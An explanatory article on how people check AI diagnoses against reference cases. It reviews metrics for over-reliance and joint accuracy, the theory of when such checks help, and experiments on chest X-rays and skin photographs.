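# Checking AI outputs against reference cases: how the method works and when it improves decisions

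## What does it mean to check an AI output against reference cases?

To check an AI output against reference cases, a person compares the case at hand with past cases whose labels are known, then decides whether to accept the AI's answer. For example, a doctor may be reading a chest X-ray that an AI has labeled "pneumothorax", meaning that air has leaked into the space around a lung. The screen also shows four other X-rays on which physicians have confirmed a pneumothorax. The doctor looks for what the four have in common, typically a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung with no blood vessels visible beyond it, and then looks for the same thing on the patient's X-ray. The doctor has grounds for accepting the label if the line is there, and can reject the label and look for another diagnosis if it is missing.

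Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, built this display and tested it with 69 physicians. The two factors are that the AI retrieves correct images and that the doctor recognizes the same disease in the film. If the AI's label is wrong, the doctor should not be able to recognize the disease. For example, if the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for a pneumothorax, it will show four genuine pneumothoraces, and the film should look unlike them. How often doctors notice the difference has to be measured.

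Solomon and colleagues distinguish three modes of deciding with an AI, and the doctor does something different in each. In the AI-decision-only mode the doctor gets bare advice: the AI's answer, perhaps with a confidence score, and nothing else. All the doctor can do is weigh that answer against an unaided reading of the film and whatever he or she knows of the AI's track record. In the explanation-based mode the doctor also gets material meant to show why the AI gave its answer. In this experiment it was a saliency map, an overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the AI, and the doctor's task is to judge whether the AI looked in a sensible place. That is evidence about the model, and only indirectly about the patient, since an AI can look at the right patch of lung and still name the wrong disease. In the verification-based mode the doctor compares the film with confirmed instances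 of the disease that the AI has named, and tries to settle whether the label is true. How the AI arrived at it drops out of the question. (The physicians scored a few points higher with the four images than in the other modes when the AI was right, and about equally badly in every mode when it was wrong.)

### Scoring the decision

Suppose an AI reads 100 films and gets 70 right. A doctor who reads the same films unaided gets 60 right. Now the doctor reads them with the AI's answers and some reference cases on the screen, and accepts or rejects each answer as follows.

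| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (70 films) | 63 | 7 |
| AI wrong (30 films) | 6 | 24 |

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, which happened on 6 of the 30 films the AI got wrong, or 20%. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, which happened on 7 of the other 70, or 10%. Error-detection accuracy is the share of AI answers that the person correctly judges to be right or wrong, without having to supply the right answer. Here the person accepted 63 right answers and rejected 24 wrong ones out of 100, so the accuracy is 87%. Some experiments ask only for this judgment. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), for instance, participants marked answers that a generative AI had extracted from science news articles as correct or incorrect, and about 30% of the answers were wrong by design.

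The doctor also has to name a diagnosis. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with AI help. It also depends on fallback accuracy, which is how often a person who has rejected the AI's answer then finds the right one. On 7 films the doctor rejected a correct answer, leaving no right answer to find, so fallback accuracy is measured on the other 24 films where the doctor rejected the AI's answer. If the doctor gets 6 of those right, fallback accuracy is 25% and joint accuracy is 63 plus 6, or 69%. The doctor judged the AI's answers correctly 87% of the time and gained nine points over working alone, but the AI alone would have scored 70%.

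A colleague who accepts and rejects exactly the same answers, but finds the right diagnosis on 18 of the 24 films, reaches 81%. If that colleague scores 72% unaided, the result is complementary performance: joint accuracy higher than that of the person alone and of the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in terms of loss, which in this example is simply the error rate:

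loss(person with AI) < min( loss(person alone), loss(AI alone) )

A person working with an AI has to be compared with the AI alone as well as with the unaided person, because the team can beat the person and still be less accurate than the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which AI explanations had raised people's accuracy, and found that in nearly every one the AI alone would have done better still. In a study of deceptive reviews, people scored 51.1% unaided and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

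Even perfect error detection doesn't guarantee accurate final decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and classify the remaining images themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 82% right overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8). Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55%. The 27-point difference comes entirely from their accuracy without the AI.

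With two labels, rejecting one leaves the other, so fallback is automatic and joint accuracy equals error-detection accuracy. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had 14 options, so a doctor who rejected "pneumothorax" still had 13 to choose from. Four confirmed cases of pneumothorax can help a doctor see that a film doesn't show one, but they provide very little information about what else it might show.

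People can also sense an error and fail to act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21% of instances) as after a correct output (17%), when ideally they would have revised only after correct outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes from earlier work a definition of "appropriate reliance" that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

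One weakness of over-reliance and under-reliance as measures is that experimenters can score them only after learning the right answer. Fok and Weld describe a person who is 60% accurate using an AI that is 99.999% accurate. When the person is unsure, deferring to the AI is obviously sensible, but on the rare occasion when the AI errs, deferring counts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would rather grade the person's strategy by whether they deferred when the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This is a fairer way to judge a user, but it is harder to apply because someone has to estimate both probabilities for the kind of case in question, and most experiments still count outcomes.

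### Choices in designing a check

The four-image display for chest X-rays is one design among many. Anyone building such a check has to settle at least five things.

- Which labels the cases carry. Solomon and colleagues used label-matched cases, meaning cases whose label is the one the AI has just predicted. The main alternative is to show cases from every candidate label, so that the doctor sees a pneumothorax next to an effusion (fluid around the lung) and can ask which the film resembles more.
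- How similar the cases are to the one under decision. The four X-rays were canonical examples of the disease, and nobody had picked them for their resemblance to the patient's film. A designer can instead show the nearest neighbour, the stored case most similar to the current one by some computed measure. A computed measure need not match what a person would call similar.
- How many cases appear. A single case may be atypical of its label, while a dozen take time to study. Microsoft, in its design guidance on example-based explanations, lists both too few and too many examples as common pitfalls.
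- Whether the AI's answer is visible. Hiding it makes sense only when the cases carry several labels, because a row of four pneumothoraces gives the answer away.
- Whether the person decides first. In a sequential design the person commits to an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise. In a concurrent design everything appears at once, as it did for the physicians in the X-ray study.

The order of events also limits what an experimenter can learn. A concurrent design does not record what the doctor would have said about the film unaided, so when the final answer is correct, the doctor may have used the AI well or may have reached the same answer without it. This is one reason 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design. In daily practice, though, a sequential design requires the doctor to read every film in full without the AI first.

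*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that the effect of reference cases depends on which labels are searched and whether the person sees the AI's prediction. It describes two uses of the same labelled images, both with the same search method. For "justification", the system searches only the stored cases with the AI's predicted label and displays the nearest one together with the prediction. For "neutral decision support", it displays the nearest case within each possible label and withholds the prediction. A person using the neutral version has no AI answer to accept or reject, so over-reliance in the sense defined above cannot arise, and the AI can inform the person's decision only through the choice of cases.

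### From case-based reasoning to explanation by example

Deciding by comparison with stored cases comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Roger Schank and his students introduced the approach, and several working systems followed in the early 1980s, including Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, according to the history in *When Collective Knowledge Meets Crowd Knowledge in a Smart City*. The textbook cycle has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, proposed that the computer supply the cases, because computers are good at remembering, and that the person make the decision.

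Kolodner's user had cases but no machine prediction to check against them. Researchers later began attaching retrieved cases to the predictions of models that were hard to understand. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) did this in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* for models such as a neural network that predicts blood alcohol content. They wanted to make the prediction more convincing, and wrote that the ideal cases to show are ones that "reinforce the black box's prediction".

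This is why displays like the one for chest X-rays usually appear in the literature under "example-based explanation". *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), uses that heading for several kinds of example, including similar cases, prototypes that typify a class, and counterfactuals, which are the closest cases that the model labels differently. Poché and colleagues write that similar cases should reassure the user about the model's decision, and that a similar case is confusing if the model predicts something else for it.

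That confusing case may be the most useful thing on the screen for someone carrying out a check. An explanation succeeds if it conveys why the model answered as it did, whereas a check succeeds if people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A display that reassures every user about every answer could succeed as an explanation, but it would fail as a check because people would accept the wrong answers too. It also matters less in a check whether the display is faithful to the model. The four confirmed X-rays show nothing about the AI's internal computation, but they don't need to, because the doctor is using them to judge the film.

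An example from *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) shows why a case that explains an output well may not be a good way to check it. A model misreads a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the system retrieves the most similar stored case with the predicted label, an image of a 1. The retrieved image helps explain how the model confused the two digits, but it works as a check only because anyone can recognise a 6. A doctor who is unsure how to read a chest X-ray can't spot an error as easily, and seeing the most similar stored case of pneumothorax could make a wrong label look reasonable.

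Liu and colleagues point out that a designer could show the nearest case with the predicted label next to the most distant case with the other label, and users would tend to follow the prediction whether or not it was right. They call this persuasive decision support, warn that it may be unethical in practice, and use it only to test their similarity measure. Examples can also persuade people when no one intends them to. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw examples switched to correct AI advice more readily than people who saw which input features had mattered. But they were also more likely than people who saw no explanation to abandon a correct answer of their own when the AI's advice was wrong.

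Matched examples can also help users reject an AI's answer. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested a display that pairs parts of the image under decision with matching parts of stored images. They call the display an explanation but evaluated it partly as a check, and it helped users reject the AI's wrong answers more accurately than any other method they tested.

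## When should a check raise joint accuracy, in theory?

Fok and Weld argue that help with an AI's answer raises joint accuracy only so far as it lets the person check whether the answer is correct. In their main example, an AI reports whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who gets only a "yes" or "no" must either trust the AI blindly or ignore it, because checking the answer would mean solving the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, and then solve only the mazes where the path fails. Together they can then be more accurate than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

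They compare the drawn path to a certificate for an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems, but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. For example, finding a way to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match may take an exponentially long search, but checking a finished coloring only requires looking at each link once. In the maze, the AI similarly does the slow search, so the person only has to check the path, which is fast.

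Even in the maze example, a path can verify only a "yes" answer. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is "yes", but one that crosses a wall doesn't prove the answer is "no", since another path may exist. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest path. They conjecture that drawing a path to the AI's chosen exit would help the team little, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. The user would still have to trust that each path drawn was the shortest one to its exit.

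Reading a chest X-ray with 14 possible labels is more like the three-exit maze than the simple one, since four confirmed pneumothoraces show how well just one of those labels fits. Even if it fits well, other patients' films can't prove that this patient has air around the lung. They can only make that more or less likely. Fok and Weld's theory allows for such partial evidence because it treats verification as a spectrum. They think that highlighting 90% of a maze path might already make checking easy enough to help.

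Where a task falls on that spectrum depends partly on the user. Fok and Weld draw on research on human groups for the condition that people who can't solve a problem must know enough to recognize a solution. Reference cases might supply some of that knowledge. For example, a medical student who has never seen the edge of a collapsed lung can learn what it looks like from four X-rays and then look for it in a fifth.

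Common explanations, such as highlighted features, can at best reveal an obvious fault, like an AI diagnosing lung cancer from an artifact outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, and it can be right for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Reference cases have the same two problems. A wrong label may come with films that look like the patient's, and a correct label for an unusual patient may come with typical films that look nothing like the patient's.

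### Do nearest neighbours enable verification?

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 rows, each covering one task from an earlier study. For each row, they mark whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance, meaning it beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Both answers are no in 21 rows and yes in five. The other three rows have a star, which means the team beat both partners with the explanation but also did so with only the AI's answer and a confidence score. Two of the starred rows come from Bansal and colleagues. On their beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw the most influential words highlighted scored 88%.

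In the third starred row, Fok and Weld mark image classification with nearest neighbours as not enabling verification. If the same were true of reference cases in general, the theory would predict no benefit from adding them to the AI's advice.

Some evidence supports the verdict. In the study behind that row, Nguyen and colleagues found that users who saw nearest neighbours rejected 33% of an AI's wrong bird labels, while users who saw no examples rejected 41%. But the table is a weak basis for a general rule. It reduces a matter of degree to yes or no, and Fok and Weld assigned the marks already knowing the results, so they could easily have classified a method as unverifiable because it had failed. Elsewhere in their paper, they cite the same image study as one where explanations exposed a model's errors.

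One of the five successes also complicates the verdict. It is a study of the trivia game Quiz Bowl, and the table lists its explanations as "rationale". According to Bansal and colleagues, the system in that study explained its answers by showing influential training examples, with highlights connecting them to the question. So examples appear on both sides of the table. (The two papers also disagree about the result. Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, counted Quiz Bowl as a study without complementary performance, because the AI outperformed top players.)

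The verdict is therefore best read as applying to one display, in which lay users saw whole images that resembled the query and carried the predicted label. Whether users can verify the AI's answer with another set of cases depends on how different those cases look to them when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Calculating joint accuracy

The verification argument doesn't say how good a check has to be. The formula below does. Neither it nor the calculations that follow from it come from the papers cited, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Let

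- a be the AI's accuracy,
- c the share of right AI answers that the person accepts,
- r the share of wrong AI answers that the person rejects,
- f1 the fallback accuracy after rejecting a right answer, and
- f2 the fallback accuracy after rejecting a wrong answer.

The scoring example with 100 films treated a rejected right answer as lost, which amounts to setting f1 to zero. But a person who puts the AI's answer aside and works through the case afresh may come back to the same answer, and f1 allows for that. Joint accuracy J is then

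J = a[c + (1 − c)f1] + (1 − a) r f2

The first term counts the cases where the AI was right and the final decision is right too. The second counts the AI errors that the person repairs. Subtracting a gives the team's advantage over the AI alone:

J − a = (1 − a) r f2 − a(1 − c)(1 − f1)

The team is more accurate than the AI alone only if the errors it corrects, (1 − a) r f2, outnumber the right answers it changes to wrong ones, a(1 − c)(1 − f1).

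Suppose the AI is 80% accurate, and the person accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. After rejecting an answer, the person answers correctly 30% of the time if the AI was right and 40% of the time if it was wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 800 right. The person rejects 80 of those, still answers 24 correctly, and gets the other 56 wrong. Of the AI's 200 errors, the person rejects 100 and corrects 40. Together they get 784 cases right, or 78.4%, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

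This happens even though the person judges 82% of the AI's answers correctly. The person would break even by rejecting 70% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, by accepting about 93% of the right ones instead of 90%, or by finding the right diagnosis after 56% of justified rejections instead of 40%.

The condition for beating the AI can also be written as a ratio:

r / (1 − c) > [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − f1) / f2]

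The left side is how many times more often the person rejects a wrong answer than a right one. In the example this ratio is 5, and it needs to be more than 7. If the AI were 95% accurate and nothing else changed, the ratio would need to be more than 33. A check that helps with a mediocre AI can therefore lower joint accuracy with a good one, because the person has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With only two labels, f1 is 0 and f2 is 1, so the threshold is lower, at 4 for an AI that is 80% accurate.

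If the person detects errors perfectly, c and r are both 1 and the formula simplifies to a + (1 − a)f2. For Avery and Blake it gives the same 82% and 55% as before. Fok and Weld's calculation assumes that Avery and Blake are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on images in general. Cases that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, which makes f2 lower than the person's usual accuracy. If f2 is 40% and the AI is 80% accurate, even a perfect check would raise the team's accuracy only to 88%.

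Joint accuracy depends on which of the AI's answers people accept, as well as how often they accept them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. Joint accuracy could be 100% if the person overrides and corrects every wrong answer, and 33.3% if the person overrides only right ones.

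c can also rise without any improvement in r. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. Something similar may happen when the supporting material itself favors one answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, explanations written by a language model increased both trust and acceptance, and people missed more of the AI's errors.

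### Resemblance as evidence

A person who checks an answer against reference cases gets an impression: the film looks like the examples, or it doesn't. That impression is evidence about whether the AI is right, and its strength depends on how often it occurs in each case. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate, and the person sees a resemblance for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers:

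| | Looks like the examples | Doesn't look like them |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 72 | 8 |
| AI wrong (20) | 12 | 8 |

A match occurs 84 times and the AI is right in 72 of them, so a match raises the chance that it is right from 80% to about 86%. A mismatch lowers the chance to 50%. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is how often an impression occurs when the AI is right, divided by how often it occurs when the AI is wrong. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for a match and 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, for a mismatch. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by these ratios gives 6 to 1 after a match and 1 to 1 after a mismatch.

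After a mismatch, the person should still accept the AI's answer. With the fallback accuracies used above, accepting is right 50% of the time, while rejecting leads to a right final answer only 35% of the time (half of 30% plus half of 40%). The check is therefore informative, but it should never change a decision. Rejecting at every mismatch would lower joint accuracy to 77.6%. Rejecting raises accuracy only if the chance that the AI is right falls below about 36%, which would take a likelihood ratio below 1/7 (the same 7 as in the ratio above).

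How a system picks its examples affects these numbers. Suppose a confirmed case drawn at random from the predicted label resembles the patient's film 60% of the time if the label is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If the system instead searches several such cases and shows the closest, it is more likely to find a lookalike even when the label is wrong. If each case has an independent chance of resembling the film, the results are as follows.

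| Case shown | Chance that the AI is right after a match | Wrong answers with a mismatch (of 20) | Right answers with a mismatch (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 96% | 18 | 32 |
| Closest of 10 | 86% | 7 | almost none |
| Closest of 50 | 80% | 0.1 | almost none |

When the reference case is the closest of 50, a match is almost no evidence that the AI is right, because nearly every film has a match among them. A mismatch would be strong evidence that the AI is wrong, but it exposes only about one wrong answer in 200. Real archives hold thousands of cases, so the closest one will resemble almost any film.

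A little searching helps in this model. A random case fails to resemble the film for 32 of the right answers, so a mismatch is a poor reason to reject. When the case is the closest of 10, it almost always resembles the film if the answer is right, and a person who rejects at each mismatch reaches about 83% accuracy. Searching becomes a problem when it is thorough enough to find matches for wrong labels too. In principle, the person could compensate by demanding a closer resemblance when the archive is larger, but they would need to know the archive's size and how the system searched it.

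It also matters whether the person learns anything new from the examples. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation as a function of the model's input and its prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already had both and knew how the explanation was produced would learn nothing from it. Reference cases are partly an exception because their labels come from outside the model, from someone who established what was wrong with those patients. For a fixed archive, the film and the predicted label still determine which cases appear, so a doctor who had memorized the archive would gain nothing. Other people may learn something about what the disease looks like. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a language model's justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and similarly finds that improving on this measure requires suitable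 information from outside the model.

### Conditions for synergy

Several papers from 2026 try to state in general when a person and an AI together can do better than either does alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this "synergy", another term for complementary performance. They consider questions with two possible answers and record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. They assume nothing about how the person reaches the final decision.

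Suppose that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the answer they share. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- Human correction: when the person overrules the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- Algorithmic correction: when the person gives way to the AI, the person's first answer was wrong more often than right.

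If the AI is the more accurate partner, human correction is enough on its own.

They also prove a version that allows for people who change their minds after agreeing with the AI. It has two conditions. The first, already derived from the formula for J, is that cases where the AI is wrong and the final decision right outnumber cases where the AI is right and the final decision wrong. The second is the same comparison with the person's first answer in place of the AI's. These theorems only tally right and wrong answers, which makes them safe, but they describe the record of a successful team and can't be used to predict which display will produce one.

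Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and then decided. Synergy occurred in three. The largest gain was nine percentage points, but it came from a small study in which seven orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. In the four datasets without synergy, the AI was 3 to 11 points more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

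In the four failures, though, the teams seem to have fallen short of the AI mostly because clinicians too rarely switched to its answer when it was right. In one of them, the knee MRI study, the radiologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's right in 284 cases, and the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of them (84%). The radiologist was right and the AI wrong in 223 cases, and the radiologist gave up the right answer in only 21 (9%). In the other three studies, clinicians kept a wrong first answer against a correct AI 59% to 66% of the time, and gave up a right one about 15% of the time. Here a check could help most by letting clinicians recognize that the AI's label is right, as the four-image display for chest X-rays apparently did.

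### Overlapping evidence

For human correction to work, the person and the AI have to make mistakes on different cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule for combining the two partners' answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner once the correlation between their errors passes a threshold. They put this threshold at about the partners' accuracy when both are equally accurate and near chance.

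The direction of the result is plausible, but the threshold is doubtful. Guo and colleagues only sketch the proofs, and the result seems to conflict with their assumption that each partner sees a signal with bell-shaped noise. Unless the noise in two equally good signals is perfectly correlated, averaging them cancels some of it, so the average should be at least slightly better than either signal alone. Even if it were correct, the limit would not apply to reference cases, because they add evidence beyond the two answers and confidence levels.

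*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful analysis, in which the person and the AI each draw pieces of evidence, or cues, from a common pool. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The benefit of showing the person the AI's answer is the value of the information it adds, minus a penalty for the person using the answer badly.

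Two of their medical examples show how much it matters whether a doctor and an AI rely on the same evidence. In the first, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. In the second, the AI only summarizes an X-ray that an expert has already read, so it adds almost nothing to the expert's judgment, however accurate it is on its own.

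The penalty in the model comes from correlation neglect, which means treating two sources that share evidence as independent and so counting the shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues prove that seeing the AI's answer could never make a perfectly rational person, who would discount the shared evidence, less accurate. With correlation neglect, seeing the answer still helps if less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant. If more than half is redundant, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. At very high overlap, the assisted person is never more accurate than both the unaided person and the AI alone.

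*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to decisions with two possible answers and adds trust, a number that scales the weight the person puts on the AI's evidence. Its thresholds can be converted into accuracies for a person who is 76% accurate alone, ignores the correlation completely, and otherwise gives the AI full weight. At 50% overlap, the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone with any AI up to about 82% accurate. At 90% overlap, this is true only if the AI is between about 74% and 77% accurate. Below that range, the AI makes the person less accurate, and above it, the AI is more accurate alone than with the person.

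In this model, distrust can protect people from a weak AI. If the person gives the AI only half weight, a weak AI starts to do harm at 75% overlap instead of 50%, but a strong AI overtakes the team sooner.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with help. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have, and GPT-4o alone (88.4%) was more accurate than the workers who used it (85.1%). Kong and colleagues could rule out complete correlation neglect from the data, but couldn't tell how much of it there was. Estimated overlap was low, at about 20% for mathematics and close to zero for moral reasoning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence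 about the high-overlap situations where the model predicts harm. A doctor and an AI reading the same film may well be in such a situation.

Neither model includes reference cases, but they suggest what can go wrong when the cases come from the AI's own training data. Suppose many of the pneumothorax films in an archive also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. An AI trained on the archive may learn to associate the drain with the label, and then call a film a pneumothorax because it shows a drain, even though the lung has already re-expanded. The system then retrieves confirmed pneumothoraces that look very similar to the film, several of which also have drains. The doctor now seems to have two reasons to believe the label, the AI's answer and the similar cases, but both come from the same association between drains and pneumothorax in the archive.

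Given the likelihood ratios above, a doctor who mistakes the closest of 10 cases for a random one will treat a match as raising the AI's chance of being right from 80% to 96%, when it actually raises it to 86%. If the case is the closest of 50, a match leaves the chance at 80%.

Cases from the training data can still help, because the person who looks at them may notice something that the AI missed. For example, a doctor can see that the retrieved films show a collapsed lung while the patient's film shows only the tube. How much the cases add also depends on the user. Four textbook pneumothoraces largely repeat what an experienced radiologist knows but may be mostly new to a student. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to supply what people lack, as do Kong and colleagues. The equivalent for reference cases would be to take them from a different hospital, confirm their labels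 with something other than the X-ray, such as a CT scan, and choose them by a measure of similarity that the AI doesn't use to classify.

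## Do label-matched images beat bare advice and other explanations in medical diagnosis?

Two experiments compare label-matched images directly with bare advice, one on chest X-rays and one on skin photographs. In each, some users did slightly better with the images, but neither experiment found a statistically significant difference from bare advice. Little other evidence of this kind exists. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to AI for skin-cancer images. Only three measured whether the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

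### Typical cases on chest X-rays

Solomon and colleagues took 24 films from a public chest X-ray collection and split them into two sets of 12. Each set had three films apiece of pneumothorax, effusion, an enlarged heart, and a mass or nodule. Half the films were easy and half were hard. Of the 69 physicians, 25 were radiologists, and the others worked in internal medicine, anesthesiology, surgery or emergency medicine.

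Each physician read one set online, with three films in each of four modes: no AI, bare advice, advice with a saliency map, and advice with four confirmed cases of the predicted disease. The researchers assigned films to modes at random. The AI was a neural network from 2017, and the researchers picked films so that it was right on two thirds of them. They kept its accuracy low to make differences between the modes easier to see.

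| Display | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | Correct on all films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four confirmed cases | 69% | 27% | 55% |
| Saliency map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Bare advice | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is an average of the other two, weighted by the shares of films that the AI got right (two thirds) and wrong (one third).

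With the four cases, the physicians got about 55% of all films right, 12 points worse than the AI alone, which got 67%. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the physicians' "overall" accuracy, which would put them ahead of the AI, but that is the rounded figure for only the films that the AI got right.

The advantage over bare advice is also small, at five percentage points when the AI was right and zero when it was wrong. Each mode has 207 answers (69 physicians with three films each), about 138 of them on films the AI got right, so five points is about seven answers. The 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, at 57% to 81% with the four cases and 51% to 76% with bare advice.

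Averaged over the modes, physicians scored 35 points higher on films that the AI got right than on films it got wrong, and this gap did not differ significantly between modes. Physicians who saw no AI output also scored 21 points higher on the films the AI got right, presumably because those films were easier, so part of the gap was not due to the advice.

The experiment also can't show whether the four cases helped physicians notice the AI's errors, because the 27% depends both on how often physicians rejected wrong labels and on how often they then chose the right diagnosis. A physician who rightly rejects "pneumothorax" but picks another wrong diagnosis gets the same score as one who accepts it.

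Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, because their accuracy was then about the same as without AI. They also describe physicians as overly trusting, because accuracy was much lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The first interpretation is probably true of the quarter of readings where physicians could find the right answer unaided, since wrong advice did not reduce that share. In the other three quarters, following the AI would have replaced one mistake with another, leaving accuracy unchanged. The paper reports only accuracy, not how often physicians chose the AI's wrong label, so it cannot show whether they followed the AI in those readings.

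But the physicians did worse than the AI mainly because they often gave wrong answers when its advice was right. Even with the four cases on the screen, they misdiagnosed 31% of the films that the AI got right. These errors lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points relative to the AI alone, and they regained only nine by getting some of its errors right. Some of this loss may be due to how the experiment scored answers. The question was "What is your most important clinical finding?", and a physician who named a different abnormality that was also on the film would have been marked wrong.

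Solomon and colleagues give some emphasis to how accurate physicians were when they felt unsure. After each diagnosis, physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 10. When confidence was low, they were right about 30% of the time with the four cases, 15% with bare advice and 10% with saliency maps. If this held up, it would be important, because unsure physicians most need help.

The result for low-confidence answers is better treated as a hypothesis to test. The paper gives no significance test for the comparison, and these answers are only part of an already small sample. Physicians also rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the display could have changed which answers counted as low-confidence. If the four cases made some physicians hesitate over films they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly and with confidence, those correct answers would move into the low-confidence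 group and raise its accuracy, even though no diagnosis had improved. An experimenter could avoid this by asking for a confidence rating before showing the cases.

### Nearest neighbours on skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in August 2026 under a different title. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, repeats the two most prominent figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published article.

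In the first part, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They first studied a short guide to the warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 photographs, of which the AI always got 10 right and two wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

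- bare advice, with the AI's confidence;
- a GradCAM saliency map;
- three similar images with the predicted label;
- a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

GPT-4V did not make the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the other AI's label, right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons.

The similar images were the closest matches from the AI's own training images, unlike the four typical X-rays in the other experiment. The system compared embeddings (lists of numbers a model computes to represent images) and picked the two closest images with the patient's skin tone and the closest one with the opposite skin tone. As described earlier, a large search tends to find a lookalike even for a wrong label, and training images may repeat whatever misled the AI.

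About half of the participants answered once without the AI and again with it. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| GradCAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

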